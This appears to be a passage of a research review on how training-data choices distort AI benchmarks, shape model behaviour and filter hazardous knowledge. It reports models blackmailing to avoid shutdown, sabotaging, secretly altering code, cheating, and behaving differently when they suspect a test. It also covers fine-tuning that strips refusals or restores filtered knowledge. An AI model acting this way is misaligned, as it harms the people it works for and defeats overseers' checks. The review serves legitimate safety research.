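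*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the correction to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The researchers measured agreement between two benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The correction raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, this means that agreement rose from 76% of pairs to 88%. The researchers had excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had odd effects, such as failing to improve many of the models, so agreement may be lower on tests like those.

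Suitable practice data can be hard to find. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets, and its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their alternative first trains the model with reinforcement learning on a single labelled problem. The model then practises on the benchmark questions without seeing the answers, and receives a reward when its answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts.

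In their developers' reported results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points above the base model. After this practice, the lead nearly disappeared. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task. But several of those versions had been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the practice gives the base model some of the same kind of training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead, which suggests that learning from a stronger model's solutions, as in the OpenThoughts experiments, can improve a model in ways that practice alone does not.

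### Keeping the best of many attempts

Choosing the dataset with the best score can also inflate that score, even if the developer hasn't leaked any questions or practised the format. Suppose several datasets are equally good and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, as on a test of 1,000 questions with a pass rate of about 50%. On average, the best score will be too high by the following amounts.

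| Datasets tried | Expected inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 3.0 points |
| 80 | 3.9 points |

Models trained from one checkpoint share much of their error, so the inflation is usually smaller. New seeds don't remove it, because a dataset that happens to suit these 1,000 questions will suit them again. The developer needs new questions to find out whether the gain is real. Choosing among 80 mathematics microanneals could inflate Ai2's results, but the newly written sources it kept raised GSM8K by 13 to 27 points, far more than luck could explain. The risk is greater when a small gain decides between two good candidates.

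Public leaderboards have the same problem when companies can choose which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could privately test many models on the voting site Chatbot Arena and publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

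They also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points, so the gap is ordinary noise. A company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places. If the 20 points are a 95% interval, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. Real variants also differ in quality, so choosing among them can produce a better model as well as an inflated score.

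Access to the leaderboard's conversations also helps. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data brought little improvement on other tasks.

### Held-out suites

The usual defence is to hold out a suite of evaluations. When Ai2 extended Olmo 3 to longer documents, it used RULER to make its decisions. RULER consists of artificial tasks such as finding a planted fact in a long text. Ai2 saved HELMET, which also covers tasks such as summarisation, for the final checkpoints. The table gives scores at the longest length tested, about 65,000 tokens.

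| Model | RULER (guided development) | HELMET (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 88.8 | 43.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 80.7 | 41.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 79.7 | 43.2 |
| Apertus 70B | 60.3 | 35.7 |

If the team had overfitted to RULER, Olmo 3 should rank higher there than on HELMET. It ranks fourth on RULER and third on HELMET, which is reassuring, although the other developers may also have tuned their models to RULER. The two suites are not fully separate, because HELMET includes several RULER tasks. Ettinger and colleagues say the shared tasks are mostly easy, with models scoring almost perfectly, so they probably do little to make the rankings agree.

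The held-out scores cannot show which data helped. Ai2 added synthetic questions about how often a word occurs in a long passage, and RULER also contains counting tasks. The team measured the benefit of its synthetic data on RULER and ran HELMET only on the finished models, so it is unclear from the results whether practice at counting words improves other skills. Running HELMET after every experiment would have answered this, but it would also have made HELMET a second development suite.

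### New questions, altered questions and retired tests

A developer can write new questions and keep them private, but outsiders then have to trust the result. The questions also need to overlap with the training data, but only partly. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents learn from experience of business tasks, spreads simple rules across its training tasks and recombines them in its test tasks. If the training tasks showed the whole test procedure, an agent could improve by copying a template. If they were unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement would not be evidence about the agent's ability to learn.

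Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. Changing the names and numbers in a word problem reveals memorised answers, and changing the layout reveals reliance on a practised format. An altered question may also be harder, so the developer should check how a model that never saw the original does on both versions. Altered questions also lose their value once they guide development. Ai2 included GSM Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in GSM8K problems, in Olmo 3's main development suite.

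An evaluation may eventually need to be retired. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended abandoning that benchmark because of contamination and faulty grading. OpenAI found that about a sixth of the tasks, all among those that models often failed, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The best scores had reached 80.9%, so faulty tests could account for most of the remaining failures, and a score well above 84% could be a sign that a model had seen the expected solutions.

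OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Tessl, a software company, describes it as 1,865 longer tasks from public, held-out and commercial codebases, designed to resist contamination. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Switching benchmarks also makes it hard to compare new models with older ones, so developers should run both benchmarks on the same models for a while before dropping the old one.

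### When teaching to the test is legitimate

The title of the BETR paper, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, is a fair summary of the opposing view. Developers have to aim at something, and choosing data to match a varied set of tests is good teaching if those tests represent what users need. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept much of this. They compare training on the test task to the altitude training that helped runners at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers did not ban and which became a normal way to prepare.

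An assistant's familiarity with common tasks is an advantage for someone choosing one to use as it is, and Zhang and colleagues agree that direct evaluation is the right way to measure it. The dispute is about larger claims, such as that a dataset improved a model's reasoning. It also arises when a developer trains a model on scenarios that resemble a safety test.

Three checks can help to separate these explanations. The table shows what each one predicts for a gain over a control model.

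| Source of the gain | New questions in the same format | Same questions in a new format | Same practice for both models first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Disappears | May shrink | May remain |
| Practice with the format | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
| Lucky selection | Disappears | Partly remains | Partly remains |
| A better skill | Remains | Remains | Remains, unless the practice teaches the skill too |

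Higher scores on new questions could come from a better skill or from practice with the format, so a developer needs at least one of the other checks as well. Tests that nobody targeted, like the 39 other benchmarks in the BETR experiments, add evidence about how broad the improvement is. A developer who wants to claim a general improvement should choose these tests before selecting any data, because a few favourable ones are easy to find afterwards.

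## Adding data to change how a model behaves

Training a model on data that resembles a test is reasonable when the test covers most of what users need. Tests of behaviour cannot be that comprehensive, because an agent could lie, cheat or exceed its authority in far more situations than anyone can write down. Developers therefore test a few invented scenarios and use the results to estimate how the model behaves in others. If they then train on similar scenarios, the score can improve while the model's behaviour elsewhere stays the same.

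Anthropic ran into this problem after it released its Claude 4 models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of training data that the company tried to fix it with.

### A test that invites blackmail

In the main test, the model handles email for a fictional organisation. Its instructions give it a goal, such as serving American interests. From the emails it learns that an employee, Kyle, is about to wipe it with senior management's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the wipe, and the score is the share of runs in which it makes this threat. In two related scenarios, the model can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call such scenarios honeypots because they tempt the model to misbehave. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the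 same work, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes. Faulty rewards in the safety training might have encouraged the behaviour. It might have been a side effect of training for other skills. Or the safety training might not have covered this kind of situation, so that the model fell back on what its pretraining text, including a lot of science fiction, suggests an AI would do.

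They favour the last explanation. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. In a sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about a well-behaved AI lowered the misconduct rate, although the researchers had not aimed the stories at blackmail or the other honeypots.

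This is good evidence that pretraining text contributes, but it does not rule out that training for other skills contributes too. Kutasov and colleagues point out that behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, but those runs used only environments meant to make the model harmless, so they could not have revealed any harm from training on other tasks, such as coding.

### Demonstrations, reasons and advice

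The researchers first had Claude write thousands of scenarios like the honeypots, collected its responses, and kept those in which it resisted the temptation. They then tried several other kinds of data.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 22% | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with reasons in the answers | About 30 million | 22% | About 3% |
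| A larger set with reasons | About 85 million | 22% | About 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents and stories about the intended character | Not stated | 65% | 19% |

The first four rows are averages across the three honeypots for Claude Sonnet 4. The last row counts only blackmail and has a different starting point, so its 19% doesn't show that documents work less well than the other data.

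The small gain in the first row is surprising, since all of the roughly 10,000 training examples showed the model doing the right thing in a situation much like the test. To get better answers, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt to think carefully about the model's role and to act openly within established rules, then deleted it before training. The model resisted the temptation in both sets of answers, but it discussed the ethics of the choice at more length in the new ones. The advantage of the new answers remained when the researchers cut every dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

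Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions, but their comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasons. The most effective instruction also told the model to object openly to unjust rules and leave final decisions to people, so some of the gain may come from demonstrating a better policy, not only from explaining the old one.

In the "difficult advice" data, the user faces the dilemma instead of the model. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and asks the model what to do. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automatic defences disconnect more of the network without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the delay. Claude takes the problem seriously and suggests faster approval and graded responses, but declines to pick a threshold and refers the decision to the people responsible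 for the grid.

The researchers made this dataset in six steps.

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) is a long description of the values and behaviour that the company intends the model to have.
2. Generate situations in which a user needs help with a hard problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude revise the message.
5. Generate an answer, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
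6. Have Claude rewrite the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view.

Leaving out step 4 raised the misconduct rate from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 raised it to 19%, barely better than no training. Moving the dilemma to the user therefore did very little by itself, and nearly all the benefit depended on the final rewrite. The researchers did that rewrite with Sonnet 4, the model they were trying to improve. Sonnet 4 could evidently write good answers when given the constitution, and training made it more likely to act that way without the text.

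Training on three million tokens of difficult advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like data, about 28 times as much. The advice looks nothing like the honeypots, but its makers designed it to fix a known problem, that a model was willing to take extreme action to advance its interests. They began by giving Claude a summary of this problem and asking for relevant principles. They also compared many datasets on the honeypots before choosing this one. The result is strong evidence that training can carry over from giving advice to acting as an agent, but the honeypots were no longer fully held out because they had guided the choice of data.

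### A better score and less information

Anthropic also has a held-out automated assessment that covers a wider range of misconduct. Training on the test-like scenarios lowered the honeypot rate but did not improve the results of this assessment. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of the assessment.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of dilemmas, whether they involve a shutdown, money or confidential files, and the developer tests only for shutdowns. The test result, 20%, is also a good estimate for the other dilemmas. The developer then trains on shutdown scenarios until the result falls to 1%. The model still misbehaves in 20% of dilemmas about money and files, but the developer no longer has a test that reveals it. Like overfitting to a capability benchmark, this makes the model look better than it is. It also removes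 a warning, so the developer may give the model more authority.

This happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison supports the experiment's result but isn't enough to establish it alone.

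Kutasov and colleagues still think it sensible to train directly on a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). In that case the test covers nearly the whole problem.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5, this is weak evidence of broader good behaviour, because Anthropic trained that model on scenarios similar to the test. Later models' pretraining data may also have included descriptions of the test. Kutasov and colleagues used older models for their experiments partly because those models were pretrained before the test was published.

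New scenarios are more informative than the old test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the progress on blackmail, then describe simulations in which recent models from several companies secretly changed code, helped a user commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts or coached people to disclose confidential information. The researchers adjusted the scenarios to find failures, so they warn against using the rates to rank models. The cases do show that a model can score perfectly on the old test and still misbehave in many other ways.

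### Documents and stories about the model's character

The other approach uses documents instead of example conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about Claude and its constitution. They mixed in fiction about AIs that behave well, then fine-tuned the model on ordinary chats so that it could act as an assistant. The best mix reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

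A larger corpus of over 300 million tokens, including some stories, lowered the rate from above 60% to 25%, and the rate was still falling at 350 million. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and their narrators described how the AI character set boundaries or handled criticism. It is unclear whether that psychological detail matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked as well.

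When the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers, models trained on these chats recalled the constitution less accurately and made up more than models trained on the original documents. Models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less. The models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and this gap persisted in Opus 4.5.

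Later training could erase a gain made at this stage, so the researchers took four versions of a smaller model, three of them trained on the constitutional documents, and gave them all reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions that were better before this training were still better after it. This is encouraging, but a real training run also includes a great deal of reinforcement learning for coding and other skills, which may reward cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their data would prevent a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward it.

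Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to existing chat environments was a simple change that also improved the reinforcement learning. The users' requests stayed the same and the model never needed the tools, but its honeypot scores improved somewhat faster. This fits the diagnosis that the original safety training was too closely tied to plain conversation.

### Changing what a model reads about AI in pretraining

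Anthropic used its documents to train models that had already been trained on an ordinary web corpus. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of including such text from the start. The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They trained one model on the unfiltered text. For another, they replaced documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining data, with other web text. For the remaining two, they added about 1% synthetic documents to the unfiltered text. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed AIs behaving well.

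The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered only the situations in the questions based on articles, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question.

| Base model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
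|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% comes from something very close to training on the test. The fall from 40% to 6% is better evidence, because the model had to apply what it had read to new situations. But those questions had the same format and author as the others, so the model may have partly learned which kind of answer to prefer.

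The evidence that bad examples make models worse is much weaker. Each question had two options, and the researchers presented them in both orders, so a model that always picked the first would score 50%. After training on 5.5 billion tokens about misbehaving AIs, the model scored 51%, which shows no overall preference for misconduct. On the textbook questions, the extra text made no difference. Removing ordinary discussion of AI helped on both sets of questions, but less than adding good examples. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the filtered training data contained no examples of an AI facing such a choice, while many of the positive documents showed an AI considering the wrong action and rejecting it.

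All four models then had the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on the bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, perhaps because safety training can more easily correct a behaviour that the model already represents clearly. A base model that scores worse than another can therefore become the better-behaved assistant.

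Developers may not have to restart pretraining to get this benefit. When the researchers added 500 million synthetic tokens only in the last 1% of base-model training, the post-trained model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they spread about eleven times as many tokens throughout training.

Adding the positive text lowered the average of seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. Adding it throughout training lowered ARC Easy from 85% to 74%, while adding it late mostly avoided that drop but lowered MMLU from 53% to 47%. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, so the researchers trained only one per condition and could not measure how much of this was chance. They also did no reinforcement learning, and their models were too weak to test as agents.

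### When a narrow dataset changes behaviour everywhere

Bad behaviour can spread beyond the training examples, as good behaviour did in these experiments. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. The model went on to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to say that AIs should enslave humans, praise Nazi ideology and give dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

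In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not become hostile in general. In another experiment, the researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then trained a different model on those sequences without the instruction. The sequences contained numbers such as 666 and 911, and training on them produced some misaligned answers, mostly to questions formatted like the training data.

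Stopping training early would not have avoided the misalignment. An open coding model trained on insecure code learned to write it before its alignment scores diverged from those of the version trained on secure code, but it was still getting better at writing insecure code as its misalignment grew.

A developer who adds data for one skill should therefore test behaviour on unrelated questions, including some in the format of the new data. GPT-4o trained on insecure code misbehaved more when it had to answer as a Python string or in JSON, a common data format. Some repairs can also hide the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Dubiński and colleagues tried diluting the bad data, fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, and adding prompts during training that ask for the bad behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the request. The models then passed general tests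 but still misbehaved on prompts resembling the original training data.

### Why the effect spreads

Betley and colleagues think the assistant's apparent intent matters. Someone who adds flaws to code without saying so is probably malicious, unlike someone who provides them for a lesson. On this view, fine-tuning on code with undisclosed flaws makes the model more likely to imitate a malicious character, who also gives malicious answers about other things.

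Studies of the models' internals offer some support. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened internal features connected with deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Turning up a single feature made a previously well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought them nearly back to normal. The researchers also searched a million pretraining documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

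The main rival explanation is that training changes whatever parameters help with the narrow task, and some of those parameters also govern unrelated behaviour. This doesn't require the model to infer anything about a character. *Knowingly Wrong* cites work by Soligo and colleagues, which argues that a broad change is easier for the training algorithm to find than a narrow one. As this explanation would predict, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues' *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that changing the learning schedule did not produce a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed clearly better aligned elsewhere.

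*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) comes closest to testing the two against each other. Fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of harmful data involved the same small set of directions inside the model, which existed before fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, and adding them to a model without this fine-tuning caused it. Spreading the same amount of harmful data across more subjects made the effect stronger, which makes sense if each new subject is further evidence of a bad character.

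Good evidence therefore supports the character explanation of what changes inside the model. It is less clear why training produces this change, though part of the reason may be that the broad change is easy to make. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to represent different characters. If so, more text about a good character might not fully repair the damage.

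The same idea could explain why training on answers that give reasons helped so much in Anthropic's experiments. A model that passes up a chance to blackmail someone might be honest, or it might not have noticed the chance. An answer that explains why blackmail is wrong leaves less doubt about the character behind it. But positive pretraining text gives limited protection. Tice and colleagues found that theirs did not prevent emergent misalignment.

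### Models that suspect a test

All these measurements assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, an assumption that is getting harder to defend. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on tests of models before their release. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. A model can consider this possibility without believing it or acting on it, so the figure does not show how far off the scores are.

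A more direct method is to change what the model knows about the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added one sentence to a task that tempted models to cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it tested one sentence in one environment where the model was already known to cheat. Still, the 27-point drop is larger than the whole misconduct rate that Kutasov and colleagues set out to reduce in Sonnet 4.

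Suspicion could also push scores the other way. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude blackmailed partly because it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and a model that takes a scenario for fiction may behave worse than it otherwise would. In 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. As cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse.

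Adding data risks teaching a model to recognise tests and behave well in them. Training on thousands of artificial honeypots seems particularly likely to do this, though nobody has shown that it happened with Sonnet 4.5. To check for it, a developer can run each scenario on both the new model and the control, with and without a sentence saying that it is a test. If the new model's advantage is much smaller without the sentence, some of the apparent improvement depends on the model recognising that it is in a test. An equal advantage in both versions is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model may recognise a honeypot without being told.

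## Removing data to withhold a capability

A model trained to refuse a request still has the knowledge to fulfil it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of OpenAI's gpt-oss model before the company released its weights that year. After more reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do the same, and a developer can't recall the copies.

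Developers can try to keep a model from learning a dangerous subject by removing text about it before training. The aim is to make the model worse at that subject and leave it equally good at everything else, whereas quality filters remove text to make the model better. The subjects are mainly those that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and researchers mostly study harmless stand-ins for them.

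### The arithmetic of rare documents

A web corpus can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so filters often work in stages. The first stage, which takes little compute, searches for words on a list and keeps every document that contains none of them. A classifier, usually a small language model, then scores the others, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold.

Suppose 1 document in 1,000 is hazardous, and the filter catches 95% of the hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million documents, it removes 950 hazardous ones and 9,990 harmless ones, or about ten harmless documents for each hazardous one. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The first row shows what a stricter standard of proof might do, and the last row shows what a looser one might do.

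| Filter | Hazardous removed | Hazardous missed | Harmless removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 999 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 990 | 10 | 49,950 |

The middle filter removes only 1.1% of the corpus, but the harmless documents it removes are probably the ones most like the hazardous ones, such as ordinary biology papers, so most of the harmless data lost comes from one field. A test set can also make the filter look more precise than it is on the corpus. If half the test documents are hazardous, 99% of what this filter flags is hazardous, compared with less than 9% in the corpus.

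### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Its blocklist had 6,178 terms that a language model extracted from research papers. Any document with two or more of these terms went to a classifier.

The blocklist alone flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. Adding the classifier cut the midtraining figure to 4.96% at a threshold of 0.0105, or 2.02% at 0.5. The researchers mostly used the lower threshold because they preferred losing harmless text to missing hazardous text. Building both stages and running them on all the data took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

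They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a harmless stand-in. Guessing would score 25%.

| Filter | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options not shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist in pretraining, both stages in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
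| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

When the researchers compared the probabilities of the answers without showing the options together, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown, the filtered models kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from skill at taking tests. On the full WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest option scores 46%, and three models that saw the options but not the questions scored between 50% and 55%. The table leaves out the questions that all three guessed correctly, but the remaining questions may contain weaker clues.

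The filter could also have lowered scores by removing practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered and an unfiltered model the same extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice items, much like the correction that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed. The gap between their scores stayed just under 10 points, which is good evidence that the filter reduced the model's knowledge.

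General ability held up well after filtering. The average score rose from 56.1% to 57.9%, but almost all of that rise came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, so it isn't evidence that filtering makes models better.

The researchers also tried adding documents with false information about the subject. This gave no convincing extra protection and often raised WMDP-Bio scores, perhaps because even false documents taught the models the vocabulary.

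### A classifier that did best on the wrong test

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had no labelled documents, so they had Claude write harmful and harmless ones to compare classifiers. The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt describing what to flag. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hazardous documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, was 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94.

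Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers tried it as a second step after the small model. Training on the resulting data slightly raised the score on hazardous questions, whereas training on data filtered by the small model alone lowered it. Real web pages are probably too different from Claude's documents for the ranking to carry over. As with BETR, the only reliable way to judge the filter was to train on the data it kept.

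At the threshold the researchers highlight, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. They found no significant drop on general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose. However, the unfiltered model scored less than 9 points above guessing, so the result may not hold for a model that knows the subject well. The researchers also chose the filter and threshold using the same tests they report, which may make the trade-off look a little better than it is.

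### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even when only one sentence is about the targeted subject. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore tried removing individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, aiming to withhold medicine while preserving the neighbouring subject of biology. A document filter would probably keep a whole page about growing vegetables in water that mentions food poisoning in passing. The token filter replaces the words about illness with a marker and leaves them out of the loss, so the model still learns from the rest of the page. A milder version leaves the words in the text but doesn't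 train the model to predict them.

Token filtering reduced performance in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical performance. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

The 7,000 figure probably overstates the difference, because a token-filtered model has had very little practice at producing medical words, and loss on medical text is the measure most sensitive to this. Rathi and Radford acknowledge the problem and also gave their largest models exams. On two medical exams, both kinds of filtering brought scores close to guessing, which left little room for token filtering to lower them further. In free answers to medical questions, the token-filtered models did much worse than the document-filtered one.

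Token filtering also depends on accurate labels. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to filter more tokens and training a larger model, but aggressive filtering also lowers performance on everything else.

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered from its training data, although some researchers have argued that it must understand the subject to refuse reliably. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions. The token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests, while the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. Their explanation is that a token-filtered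 model can easily tell words it was trained on from words it wasn't. It was worse at distinguishing branches of medicine, so a developer could not expect it to refuse questions on one branch and answer questions on another.

### Larger models

The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the targeted capability widens as models grow, at least at the sizes researchers have tested. Rathi and Radford found this up to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found it from 50 million to 5 billion. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models of protein sequences. As the models grew, the unfiltered ones improved quickly on viral proteins, and the filtered ones improved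 much more slowly.

The trend could still reverse. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. At the rates in the middle row of the earlier table, a corpus the size of the one in Deep Ignorance (410 million documents) would retain about 20,000 hazardous documents.

### How much training restores the knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues attacked their models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens about the withheld subject in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by post-training methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, but it did not give the filtered models the withheld knowledge.

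Data filtering can be cheap to reverse. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would take under $100 of computing for someone who already has suitable text. Getting that text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues suggested in 2025 that good data could become a key bottleneck for attackers, since producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. That argument is weaker where the data is public. Maiwald and colleagues used public sequences to restore nearly all the lost performance of their largest protein model for under $80.

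In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the knowledge harder to restore. Their method removes medical documents, then periodically takes a training step that makes the model worse at predicting some of them. The table shows how much medical text each model of about a billion parameters needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

| Method | Medical tokens needed | Change in general loss |
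|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | −0.02 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million | +0.06 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | +0.06 |
| Document filtering with suppression (DETER) | 2.09 million | +0.01 |

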